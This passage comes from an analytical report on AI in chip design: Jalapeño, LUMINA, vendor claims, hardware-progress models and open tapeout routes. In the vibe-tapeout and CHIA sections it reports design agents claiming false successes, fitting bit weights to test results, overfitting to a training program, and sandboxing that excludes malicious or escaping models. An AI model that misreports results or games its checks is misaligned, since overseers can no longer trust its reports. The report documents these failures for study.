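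Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models answered a set of maths problems about as accurately as on Nvidia chips. They also give several caveats:

- OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis didn't run its full set of tests.
- There are no results from AgentX, a SemiAnalysis test with long conversations that is closer to real use.
- The models weren't the newest or largest open ones, which are harder to run on a new chip.
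- Nvidia's Rubin is a fairer rival than the GB200 and GB300, because it uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already reaching customers.

Even compared with Rubin's published results from July 2026, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about the same number per dollar, without the multi-token prediction that Rubin was using. Software for both chips was still at an early stage, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes Jalapeño's software as a weak point. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* reports that OpenAI has no plans to sell the chip, so outside laboratories may have trouble repeating the tests.

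Jalapeño is probably a very good inference chip, but its performance is weak evidence that AI sped up its design. Shan and colleagues attribute much of that performance to an architecture that keeps data close to the cores that need it.

### AI-guided exploration of GPU architecture

AI can also help at the start of a project, when architects decide how many cores, memory channels and links a chip should have. *LUMINA* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a project from Microsoft Research in China, used a language model to search about 4.7 million possible designs for a group of eight GPUs. Each candidate the model chose was simulated running GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Twenty detailed simulations take about a week, so simulating every design this way would take about 4,500 years.

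LUMINA first uses a language model to read the simulator's code and find which parameters affect which results. It then changes parameters slightly to measure their effects. During the search, it simulates a design, finds what slows the design down most, adds resources there and removes some elsewhere. It records each result and uses it to correct its estimates.

Within 20 simulations, LUMINA found six designs that were smaller than Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, and faster at producing both the first token of an answer and later tokens. The conventional search methods found none. The best compromise among the six has 64 cores instead of the A100's 108, but each core has larger matrix engines, and the chip has twice as many links to other chips. It takes up 23% less area than the A100, and it produces the first token in 28% less time and later tokens in 5% less time.

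The simulator's estimates can differ from real hardware by up to 10%, so the 5% gain may not be real. The improvements in area and first-token time are much larger than that margin. Zhang and colleagues also write that this design is 1.77 times as good as the A100 in later-token speed per unit of area, but their own figures give 1 / (0.947 × 0.772) = 1.37. They appear to have swapped this design's number with another design's.

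LUMINA's success also depended on people. On 30 questions about tuning a design, the best of three open models chose the right answer 40% of the time. After the researchers studied the models' typical mistakes and wrote rules to prevent them, that model scored 63%.

Judged by the five questions, LUMINA's comparison is cleaner than Jalapeño's because every method searched the same designs with the same number of simulations. But it covers only one early stage of chip design. Nobody has built the designs, the search didn't optimise power, and the A100 was built to handle many tasks besides running GPT-3. An architect could use LUMINA to choose candidates for closer study, but would still need months of work to turn one into a chip.

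### What other companies report

The large EDA companies report much higher numbers than OpenAI, usually for single tasks. Burke (2026), in *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*, collected claims from a July industry conference. Cadence claimed to validate RTL more than 40 times as fast, and Synopsys responded with its claim of up to 50 times, mentioned in the previous section. Burke notes that the Synopsys figure still lacks an audited baseline.

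Even if these claims are accurate, the speedups have a limited effect on a whole project. In Siemens' survey, verification took about half of project time. If all verification became 50 times as fast and nothing else changed, a project would take 0.5 + 0.5/50 = 51% of its former time. At 40 times as fast, it would take 51.25%, so the difference between the two companies' claims hardly matters to a customer.

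Cadence's figures for AuraStack, its agent for circuit boards and packaging, show the same pattern. The company claims that AuraStack makes simulation up to 20 times faster and workflows up to 15 times faster, but gets products to market only up to twice as fast, which is the figure that matters most to a customer.

Siemens reports that its software characterises cell libraries (measures each cell's speed and power use) more than 10 times as fast. Nvidia reports that its Vera processor runs two verification programs up to 1.5 times as fast as before. This measured gain comes from faster hardware, so it isn't evidence that AI agents design chips faster. According to Synopsys, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that all of Nvidia's engineers will work with many Synopsys agents, but this is a plan and doesn't show how much time the agents would save.

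Startups mostly report money and customers. According to Huxiu, ChipAgents said in July 2026 that more than 120 semiconductor companies had deployed its product and that its recurring revenue had grown sixfold in half a year. These figures show demand, but many of the customers may still be running trials. In a typical trial, a team of fewer than ten people uses four or five licences for a year or more before the company decides whether to expand. Some customers test agents on old designs and could compare the results with the original schedule, which would be better evidence than most vendors publish.

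Ricursive, founded by AlphaChip's creators, raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026. Huxiu places Ricursive and Cognichip among startups that want to deliver finished designs or chips, and expects them to take longer to earn money than companies that sell agents. A completed customer chip with a documented schedule would be better evidence of what these companies can do than their funding, which reflects investors' hopes.

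The design time reported for the 2023 Chinese processor described earlier is a poor guide to how much time a Chinese company could save on a modern accelerator, because that processor came from a research institute and was far simpler.

Surveys of engineers could show whether large savings are common. First-silicon success fell in Siemens' 2026 survey, so there is no sign yet that AI has made chips more reliable across the industry. Growing chip complexity could be hiding an improvement, though. A group with no commercial stake could learn more by asking companies for the hours they logged on similar blocks before and after they adopted AI agents.

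## Estimating how much faster AI hardware would improve

If chips took half as long to design, AI hardware would improve less than twice as fast, because factories would still need time to manufacture the chips and engineers would still need time to test and install them. Estimating the effect requires knowing how fast accelerators already improve, where those gains come from and how long each step from design to installation takes.

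### How fast accelerators improve now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which means it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate divides the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Progress comes in jumps. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

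*What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that performance per watt has grown by about 40% a year. It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, but growth of 40% a year would mean doubling in 2.1 years. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives two years. In the Epoch guide's own example, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is growth of only 32% a year. A range of 30 to 40% is therefore safer than a single figure.

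### Where the gains come from

Accelerators have improved through better manufacturing processes, architecture, number formats and memory. Epoch AI doesn't say how much each contributed. In a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, Bill Dally of Nvidia said that a single Nvidia GPU had become about 1,000 times as fast at inference in ten years, and he split that gain into four factors. The factors multiply to 1,000, so each one's share in the table is its logarithm divided by ln 1,000. Number formats contributed a factor of 16, so their share is ln 16 / ln 1,000 = 40%.

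| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that do more work at once, such as multiplying small matrices | 12.5 | 37% |
| Newer manufacturing processes | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 10% |

Smaller number formats were the largest source of speed gains, but engineers have already made nearly all of those gains. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 4 bits to 1 would only quadruple the speed, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

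Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year already excludes gains from shorter number formats. It tracks a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. Without number formats, Dally's factors multiply to a 62.5-fold gain, and manufacturing accounts for 22% of it. Most of the rest comes from design, the part AI agents could speed up most directly.

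Dally's list doesn't include memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, a 2023 study of 47 accelerators, found that memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory, doubled only every four years. Bandwidth has grown faster in the newest chips. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has about 3.3 terabytes a second. Shan and colleagues give 15.4 terabytes a second for Jalapeño, due four years later, which is a doubling every 1.8 years.

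Memory usually limits how fast a model generates an answer, so peak performance can understate recent progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computation.

### The cost of AI falls much faster than the cost of chips

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 a year. Dividing the logarithms gives hardware's share of that fall:

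ln 1.49 / ln 13 = 0.40 / 2.56 = 16%

Since 13 = 1.49 × 8.7, factors other than hardware together made AI 8.7 times cheaper each year. These include better algorithms, smaller models, software that makes fuller use of each chip, and competition between AI companies. Some companies may also sell below cost, which would make the technology look cheaper than it is.

The 16% is a rough figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found costs falling more slowly, by 5 to 10 times a year, which would put hardware's share at 17 to 25%. The share also grows as a capability gets older. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new capability falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, when hardware could account for about a quarter of the fall. If performance per dollar for AI agents has outpaced raw computation per dollar by the same ratio as capacity has (4.6 / 2.6 = 1.8), hardware's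 share is about 38%.

Hardware still accounts for the smaller part of the fall in cost on all of these estimates. If AI doubled the pace of hardware progress, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 1.49² = 2.2 a year. The cost of a given capability would then fall by a factor of 8.7 × 2.2 = 19 a year instead of 13, if everything else continued as before.

### How much time faster design could save

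Jalapeño took nine months from the first RTL to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI plans to start deploying it by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out, which makes 22 months in all. If AI makes design s times as fast and nothing else changes, the speedup of the whole project is:

speedup = (9 + 13) / (9/s + 13)

Halving the design time from 9 months to 4.5 would cut the total from 22 months to 17.5, so the chip would arrive 1.26 times as fast. Even if design were instant, the other 13 months would remain, a speedup of only 1.7 times.

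The table compares three choices of start and end. The last ends in late 2027, when Shan and colleagues expect most of the output.

| Period | Actual or planned | Design time halved | Instant design |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RTL to first deployment | 22 months | 17.5 (1.26 times as fast) | 13 (1.7 times) |
| First hiring to first deployment | 29 months | 21 (1.4 times) | 13 (2.2 times) |
| First RTL to most of the output | 34 months | 29.5 (1.15 times) | 25 (1.4 times) |

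A company that takes longer to design a chip has more to gain from faster design. If design took 24 months and the later steps still took 13, halving the design time would cut the project from 37 months to 25, making it about 1.5 times as fast.

AI could also shorten the 13 months after tape-out. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI had been testing actual chips for three months by August 2026, nine months after tape-out, so manufacturing and packaging had taken about six. The rest of the time goes into testing, software and a revised version of the chip, and AI can help with all of these. If the first version had been ready to install in August, instant design would have cut the project from 22 months to nine, making it 22 / 9 = 2.4 times as fast.

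### Why yearly progress can be faster or slower

These calculations describe a company that finishes one chip before starting the next, but most companies overlap their projects. In August 2026, OpenAI's second-generation chip was already deep in development and its third was taking shape, although the first had not yet entered service. A company that staggers three three-year projects can release a chip every year. Its yearly progress depends on how often it releases a chip and how much better each one is, so it can progress quickly even if each project is long.

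If the company keeps releasing one chip a year, faster design produces a one-time gain in performance per dollar. Engineers can start each project later and use newer ideas. At 49% progress a year, starting 4.5 months later gives each chip up to 1.49^(4.5/12) = 1.16 times the performance per dollar it would have had. Performance per dollar still grows at 49% a year after that.

To raise the growth rate, the company has to use the time it saves to design more or better chips. If agents halve the work per design, the same engineers can run twice as many projects. They could try riskier architectures, or design one chip for training and another for inference.

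More companies could also design their own chips and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because the comparison uses the production cost of Google's chip but the selling price of Nvidia's. A gain of that size equals more than two years of normal progress, but a company can make it only once.

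Factory capacity limits how much faster AI hardware could improve. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of about 1.5, so higher spending must account for the remaining factor of about 1.7, which is slightly more.

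Finishing a chip design doesn't create more memory or factory space, so two new chips may just compete for the same supply. During a shortage, a new design still helps if it gets more computation from each wafer, but not if it is merely finished sooner. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so the shortage may last.

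Old chips also stay in use. Epoch AI found that developers were still training leading models on a given top chip a median of 3.9 years after its release. The average chip in data centres therefore improves later than the newest chip on sale.

### Three feedback loops

Better chips can run more AI, and that AI can do more chip research, a loop of recursive self-improvement through hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, distinguish this loop from a software loop and a chip production loop. They expect the software loop to be the fastest and the chip production loop to be the slowest. The delays in the table are rough estimates for today's industry.

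| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen before AI benefits | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | algorithms, data and training methods | a developer trains or updates a model | weeks to months |
| Chip technology | chip designs and manufacturing processes | a factory makes the new chips and a data centre installs them | one to two years |
| Chip production | the number of chips | companies build factories and the machines inside them | several years |

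AI-written kernels belong to the software loop, and AI-written RTL belongs to the chip technology loop. The chip technology loop also includes research on transistors and materials, which chip design agents don't do.

Davidson and colleagues argue that each loop by itself could accelerate AI progress. If software progress stalled, the two hardware loops could still drive rapid growth, though it would start more gradually. The loops also reinforce each other, since cheaper chips allow more software experiments and better software makes each chip more useful.

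### When feedback makes progress accelerate

Whether a loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement adds research capacity, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Economists often describe this with the following equation, which leaves out constants:

dA/dt = A^f × R^l

- **A** is the level of chip technology, for example the amount of computation a dollar buys.
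- **dA/dt** is the amount by which A rises in a given time.
- **R** is research effort.
- **f** measures how past progress affects new progress. If f is 1, a given effort always produces the same percentage gain. If f is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort.
- **l** measures how much extra effort helps. If l is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. If l is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only 41% faster, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work.

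Now suppose AI does all the research on a constant budget. Chips that are twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = c × A, where c is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c^l × A^(f + l)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = c^l × A^(f + l − 1)

If f + l is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. If the sum is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If it is below 1, chips keep improving but the growth rate falls.

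If f + l = 1.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If one doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1.74 years and the one after that 1.52. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about 15 years in total. No real technology can improve without limit in a finite time, so the equation must stop applying at some point.

### What Moore's law shows about the condition

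The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This seems to count against the feedback argument, since it shows f is below 1.

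But the condition concerns f + l, and the same data can be used to estimate it. From 1971 to 2014, transistor density doubled about 21.5 times, while research effort doubled log₂ 18 = 4.2 times. Growth was roughly steady, so the extra effort must have just made up for the extra difficulty:

(1 − f) × 21.5 = l × 4.2

This gives 1 − f = 0.19 × l, and therefore:

f + l = 1 + 0.81 × l

The sum is above 1 for any positive l. For example, it is 1.81 if l is 1 and 1.40 if l is 0.5. Chips became about 3 million times as dense while research effort grew 18-fold. If research effort had grown as fast as the chips improved, as it does in the feedback argument, it would also have grown about 3 million-fold.

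The weak point is therefore the assumption that research effort grows in proportion to A. Chip research needs laboratories, test wafers and expensive machines as well as thinking, and more AI supplies only the thinking. Let s be the percentage by which total research effort rises when A rises by 1%. The condition for acceleration becomes f + s × l > 1, and with the figures for Moore's law, s has to be above 0.19. Each doubling of chip technology then has to raise research effort by more than 14% (2^0.19 = 1.14).

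That requirement is easy to meet only if AI does most of the research. If AI contributes 10% of the effort, doubling its contribution raises the total by only 10%. Progress would then slow unless people also increased their effort, as they have for the past fifty years.

The threshold for s may also be higher than the one calculated from the Moore's law figures, because chipmakers benefited from advances in optics, chemistry and software that Bloom and colleagues may not have fully counted as chip research. If those advances produced half of the density gains, s has to be above 0.39 instead. Density is also not the same as performance per dollar, and past returns may not continue.

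### Experiments, factories, energy and physics

Experiments seriously limit how fast hardware can improve because each one takes time. If a test wafer spends three to four months in the factory, a team that needs each result before planning the next test can complete only three or four rounds a year, no matter how many AI researchers it has. AI could ease this limit by choosing more informative experiments, running many at once and replacing some with simulation. OpenAI already has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5% of the measured value, according to Shan and colleagues. But predicting how fast a known chip runs a program is much easier than predicting how a new transistor material will behave.

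In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects physical research to advance proportionally less than digital research by 2030, and adds that abundant digital research would give companies strong incentives to remove the physical bottlenecks.

The replies about factories are weaker, at least for the next few years. Better technology improves only the chips that factories can make, and a new factory takes years to build. AI could help existing factories make more working chips with the same machines by reducing defects. Eventually, AI and robots might also build factories faster, but no one has yet shown this at scale.

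Power limits how many chips a company can run, but a more efficient chip does more computation with the same power. Companies can also install gas turbines at the data centre instead of waiting for a grid connection, as Shan and colleagues point out. Still, Epoch AI finds that the power needed per dollar of AI chips has stayed roughly flat, so if companies keep spending more on chips each year, their power needs will grow about as fast as their spending.

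Physics ultimately limits how much chips can improve, because transistor parts are approaching the size of atoms and number formats can't go below one bit. Davidson and colleagues argue that effective compute, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, could still grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That figure combines all three loops, so it doesn't show how much a single chip can improve. Progress could also slow well before those limits if engineers exhaust today's kind of transistor long before they find a replacement.

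Delays and factory capacity are likely to matter most of these limits over the next five years. The Moore's law data suggest that ideas won't run out first.

### Three scenarios for 2026 to 2031

A simple model can show how much the assumptions matter. Performance per dollar now grows at a continuous rate of 0.40 a year, because e^0.40 = 1.49. Assume that half of this comes from design and half from manufacturing and memory. Dally's figures would give design a larger share, but they leave out memory and price, which depend heavily on factories. If AI makes design progress d times as fast and manufacturing progress m times as fast, the new rate is:

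rate = 0.20 × d + 0.20 × m

**Manufacturing limits progress.** In this scenario, AI makes design progress 1.25 times as fast and has no effect on manufacturing. That speedup is about equal to an extra 5% improvement in each yearly generation, which is near the middle of the range estimated earlier for the die area that AI saved on Jalapeño.

**AI speeds up research.** Design progress doubles, and manufacturing progress becomes 1.25 times as fast because AI helps to plan experiments and reduce defects.

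**Feedback takes hold.** Progress starts as in the previous scenario, and better chips then add to research effort. With f = 0.81, l = 1 and s = 0.39, the exponent f + s × l − 1 is 0.2. The effect arrives two years late, because companies have to make and install the chips first:

rate in year t = 0.65 × (A in year t − 2)^0.2

A starts at 1, and there is no feedback in the first two years. The last column of the table assumes that factors other than hardware keep making AI 8.7 times cheaper each year.

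| Scenario | Growth in performance per dollar | Total after five years | Yearly fall in the cost of a given AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 49% a year | 7 times | 13 times |
| Factories set the pace | 57% a year | 9 times | 14 times |
| AI speeds up research | 92% a year | 26 times | 17 times |
| Feedback takes hold | 92% a year, rising to 163% | 40 times | 17 times, rising to 23 |

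The most important assumption is d, the effect of AI on the pace of design improvements. In the scenario where AI speeds up research, raising d from 1.25 to 3 increases the five-year total from 12 times to 70 times. Raising design's share of current progress from a quarter to three-quarters increases it only from 18 times to 38 times.

Without the two-year delay, AI hardware in the feedback scenario would improve about 190-fold in five years instead of 40-fold. People who picture hardware feedback as an explosion often leave this delay out. The delay doesn't stop the acceleration, but it gives people time to notice it.

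Current evidence best fits the scenario in which factories limit how fast AI hardware improves. The known savings on Jalapeño were small, and no company has shown that AI doubles the yearly improvement of its chips. But design agents are improving quickly, so by 2031 the scenario in which AI speeds up research may be more realistic.

### Published forecasts and their record

Hardware forecasts usually extend an existing trend, such as Moore's law or "Huang's law". Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, holds that GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law predicts. Epoch AI lists its doubling time as 1.08 years. The table compares each trend's prediction for the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements of performance per dollar.

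| Trend | Doubling time | Rise by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU performance per dollar since the early 2010s | 2.5 years | 2.1 times |
| Moore's law | 2 years | 2.6 times |
| Huang's law | 1.08 years | 5.8 times |
| Measured | | 2.5 times |

The slower trends did well and Huang's law did badly. The test is partly unfair to Huang's law, which concerns performance per chip and doesn't account for Nvidia's price increases. The law can also include gains from shorter number formats, which Epoch AI's measure leaves out. The trend since the early 2010s has an advantage because it already includes the years it is used to predict.

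Extrapolating from short trends is risky. Someone who extended the 6% growth rate of 2023 and early 2024 would have expected performance per dollar to rise by about 9% by the end of 2025, but it roughly doubled. Extrapolating from the Blackwell jump now could overestimate future growth.

Forecasts of AI-driven acceleration are much bolder. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's March 2025 estimate that feedback would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and could compress ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Both forecasts depend on AI taking over much of the research, so it is too early to judge their accuracy.

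Davidson's estimate is based mainly on returns to software research, so it doesn't transfer directly to chips. Three years of hardware progress in one year would multiply performance per dollar by 1.49³ ≈ 3.3. Even in the feedback scenario, the annual factor reaches only 2.6 by 2031.

Verkor predicts that chips will reach tape-out in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36, and this prediction will be easier to check. Using the midpoint of each range and adding 13 months from tape-out to deployment, a project would take 17.5 months instead of 40, or 2.3 times as fast. Nobody has yet reported a leading-edge chip that went from specification to tape-out in six months.

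## Open-source tools, export controls and who can design chips

Free software now covers every step from Verilog to the finished layout of a small chip. A factory will make the chip for a few hundred to several thousand dollars, but only on processes that leading companies adopted more than twenty years ago. The newest processes and most of the parts in an AI accelerator remain closed, partly for commercial reasons and partly because governments restrict their sale.

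### From Verilog to a real chip

A small team can turn its Verilog into a layout with Verilator, Yosys, OpenROAD and the other open tools described in the first section, if it has an open PDK from a real factory. SkyWater's SKY130 and IHP's kit are for 130-nanometre processes, and GlobalFoundries' GF180MCU is for a 180-nanometre process.

Most small teams can't afford their own set of masks, so they join a production run in which many designs share one set. *Manufacturing*, in the GF180MCU PDK documentation, lists Tiny Tapeout as the cheapest and easiest route. Tiny Tapeout puts hundreds of designs on one die and sells space in tiles. A tile holds roughly 1,000 gates, so the 4-bit counter fits easily in one. According to Tiny Tapeout (2025), a tile on a 2025 run at IHP cost €50, plus €100 for a test board and €25 for shipping.

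The company wafer.space gives each customer a whole die. Its *gf180mcu run 1* lists 1,000 dies of up to 19.67 square millimetres for $7,000. *gf180mcu run 3* advertises dies from $2 each, though these are probably smaller. IHP also sells space directly and quoted its prices in August 2025.

| Service | Process | Price | What the customer gets | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Tapeout | 130 or 180 nm | €175 for one tile, board and shipping (2025) | a test board with a shared chip | 6 to 13 months |
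| wafer.space | 180 nm | $7,000, or about $360 per mm² | 1,000 bare dies | about 6 months |
| IHP | 130 nm | €1,000 to €1,500 per mm² | 20 bare dies | 6 to 8 months |

Newer processes cost far more. Europractice, which arranges shared manufacturing runs for universities and companies, lists GlobalFoundries' 28-nanometre process at €12,430 per square millimetre and its 12-nanometre process at more than €31,000. A die the size of wafer.space's would cost over €600,000 at 12 nanometres.

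Manufacturing accounts for only part of these long waits. wafer.space reported that its first wafers spent 12 weeks at the factory, about half the time between the end of sales and the first deliveries. On Tiny Tapeout's 2026 schedule, the GlobalFoundries runs ship just under six months after closing, and one IHP run takes more than twelve months. An agent that designs a small chip in a day instead of a month therefore shortens the project by a few weeks at most.

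Access also depends on a few small companies. Efabless, which organised most open SKY130 runs, closed unexpectedly in early 2025 after a funding round failed. Tiny Tapeout cancelled one run, and customers of another waited 15 months for their chips. New organisers have since taken over, and designs on Tiny Tapeout's runs rose from 957 in 2024 to 1,964 in 2026, counting each run by its closing date.

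Chips made with an open design kit can still carry restrictions on who may own them. The German government paid for some of IHP's manufacturing runs on the condition that the chips stay in the EU or Switzerland, and Tiny Tapeout could only lend them to customers. NW-AI Hub (2026), an American programme for new AI hardware, offers a shared 28-nanometre run to about 20 to 25 projects, but only US organisations may take part and the chips may not leave the country.

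### Why a factory can't make an ASAP7 layout

Some of the best results from design agents, including the VerCore processor, use a design kit called ASAP7. Researchers at Arizona State University and Arm created it from published information and reasonable assumptions about a 7-nanometre process. It lets students and researchers practise designing with small transistors without signing a confidentiality agreement.

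No factory has a production line that matches the assumptions in the ASAP7 kit. A layout consists of shapes on numbered layers, and the permitted widths, spacings and connections differ between factories. The cells in an ASAP7 layout would break a real factory's rules, and their transistors would run at different speeds from those in the kit's models. The kit also lacks many parts of a complete chip, such as the circuits that connect the chip to the outside and protect it from static electricity.

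The RTL is still useful because an engineer with access to a real 7-nanometre kit could use it to synthesise VerCore again, choose memories, and redo place and route and timing closure. The resulting clock rate might be higher or lower than 1.48 GHz.

### A vibe tapeout on SKY130

"Vibe coding" means describing what you want to an AI and running the resulting code without reading it closely. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) tested the same approach on an analogue circuit, where small layout details can ruin a correct design.

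The circuit was a converter that turns a voltage into an 11-bit number 5.12 million times a second. It uses binary search, first deciding whether the voltage is in the upper or lower half of the range, then repeatedly halving the range that remains. A bank of capacitors sets the size of each step, so the ratios between their values must be accurate.

Yoshioka gave the task to three agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, a general model with no extra training in circuit design. The first received a description of a 65-nanometre converter from his own group, without the factory's confidential details. The second received only the specification. The third also had to write and test simple models of every block before designing any circuits. All three got the same layout advice, area targets and review questions.

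A separate supervising agent recalculated each result from the raw simulation data. If a design agent got stuck, the supervisor could call a helper based on a stronger model. Yoshioka set the goals and occasionally gave advice.

| | With a reference design | Specification only | Models first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal quality before layout | 66.0 dB | 61.2 dB | 66.8 dB |
| After the first layout | 57.7 dB | 52.2 dB | 53.9 dB |
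| After the final layout (target 60 dB) | 63.7 dB | 59.9 dB | 62.0 dB |
| Area | 0.036 mm² | 0.100 mm² | 0.055 mm² |
| Time to finish | 18.9 hours | not finished | 26.8 hours |
| Extra help | none | four pieces of human advice and a helper | a helper |

Signal quality here is the ratio of the signal to noise and distortion. Engineers convert it to an effective number of bits:

effective bits = (ratio in dB − 1.76) / 6.02

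The first agent's circuit had 10.7 effective bits before layout. The first layout reduced this to 9.3, and repairs raised it to 10.3 by the end.

This agent looked for the cause of the loss by removing one kind of unwanted electrical effect at a time from the simulation. It found that some capacitors had longer wires than others, which added unequal amounts of capacitance and upset the ratios between them. It moved the capacitors into concentric rings, predicted a result of 63.9 dB and measured 63.6 dB. Yoshioka had advised all three agents at the start of layout to give every capacitor equal wiring, but this agent identified uneven wiring as the cause of the loss on its own.

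The agents also reported successes that weren't real. One measurement of 67.0 dB came from a quirk in the tool that estimates wiring effects, and the correct figure was 57.7 dB. A logic block passed the wiring check although it was missing some connections. Near the deadline, the helper reached 61.8 dB on the specification-only design by choosing the weight of each bit after seeing the test results, which a real chip couldn't do without calibration. The supervisor rejected that result.

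The two finished designs used 48 and 59 femtojoules per conversion step, compared with 85 and 109 for two human designs on SKY130. But the simulations left out random noise and random differences between components, which make a real converter worse. Yoshioka also ran only one agent under each condition and didn't manufacture the designs. The experiment is good evidence that a general agent can adapt an existing analogue design to an open process, but weaker evidence that the resulting chip would perform as well as one designed by a human.

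Confidentiality made the same work harder on a commercial 65-nanometre process. Yoshioka's licence didn't allow him to send the PDK to a model in the cloud, so he ran open-weight models on his university's servers. Kimi K3 passed five of six shorter tasks and MiniMax M3 passed two. Neither could diagnose the faults in a voltage regulator from its symptoms. Besides being free, open kits therefore let small teams use stronger models, at least until local models catch up or factories let customers send their kits to cloud models.

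### CHIA and the cost of running many agents

CHIA, the open framework that Cui and colleagues released in June 2026, connects agents to simulators, FPGAs and layout tools. A researcher writes a Python program to set the order of the steps. For example, an agent might write RTL, which several machines then test in parallel. If the RTL fails, an evaluation program sends it back to the agent. The researcher can also let the agent decide when to run a tool.

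The framework keeps the agent in a separate software environment, where it can't alter the tests or read a confidential PDK. Cui and colleagues designed this separation to guard against a model's mistakes, and explicitly left malicious models out of their threat model. A group worried about an agent that tries to escape its restrictions would need stronger protection.

In one experiment, an agent rewrote a fast software simulator to match the timing of the BOOM processor. The work took 202 rounds over 10.5 days and cost $2,356 in model charges. The simulator's cycle counts came within 3% of the real design's on 36 training programs, and within 7% on average on programs hidden from the agent. In one round, the agent added a setting tuned to a single training program, which made the simulator much less accurate on a hidden program.

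A university group can afford $2,356. The experiment described earlier, in which agents added instructions to BOOM, ran on a shared cluster of 28 machines with 1,024 processor cores. The new instructions made standard programs 3.5 to 5% faster and cryptographic programs about ten times as fast. The researchers checked the timing on SKY130 and on a commercial 16-nanometre process, so even this open project needed a closed kit to test whether its results would hold at a modern factory.

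### How far open GPUs are from commercial ones

Vortex, the open GPU mentioned earlier, runs ordinary GPU programs on an FPGA. Its developers reported in 2021 that a version with 32 cores could do 25.6 billion calculations a second at 200 MHz. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 19.5 trillion on the same type of 32-bit number without using its matrix engines, about 760 times as many. The ratio has three parts:

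54 × 7.05 × 2 = 761

The A100 has 54 times as many arithmetic lanes as Vortex and a clock 7.05 times as fast. Each A100 lane can also multiply and add in one step, which counts as two calculations. Vortex would run faster as a manufactured chip, and its developers could add more cores, so much of the performance gap comes from size and manufacturing. But more lanes would help only if memory could supply data fast enough. Nvidia's chips have far faster memory, links between GPUs, and software developed over many years.

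Other open projects cover part of an accelerator. Berkeley's Gemmini generates matrix engines of different sizes. In 2017, Nvidia released the RTL of NVDLA, an inference block for small devices. Both are useful starting points for an agent or a student, and some engineers have used them in real chips, but no open design comes close to a current data-centre accelerator.

### What remains closed

Factories give their leading-edge PDKs only to selected customers under confidentiality agreements. Those customers also license component designs that have already worked in silicon, such as the circuits that exchange data with fast memory or another chip. These circuits are partly analogue and must suit a particular manufacturing process. An AI agent may be able to draft such a circuit, but only a manufactured test chip can show that it works at full speed, and each test chip costs money and takes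 months.

Only a few companies make high-bandwidth memory in volume, and an open memory controller doesn't help a team that can't buy the memory. Advanced packaging has its own confidential rules. The Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* warns that if packaging stays on closed platforms, startups and public research groups in Europe may lose access to an important part of chip design. It promotes an assembly design kit, which would give designers information about the package early in a design.

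Even a company that has all of these still needs factory capacity, and much larger customers compete for the same wafers.

### Controls on design software

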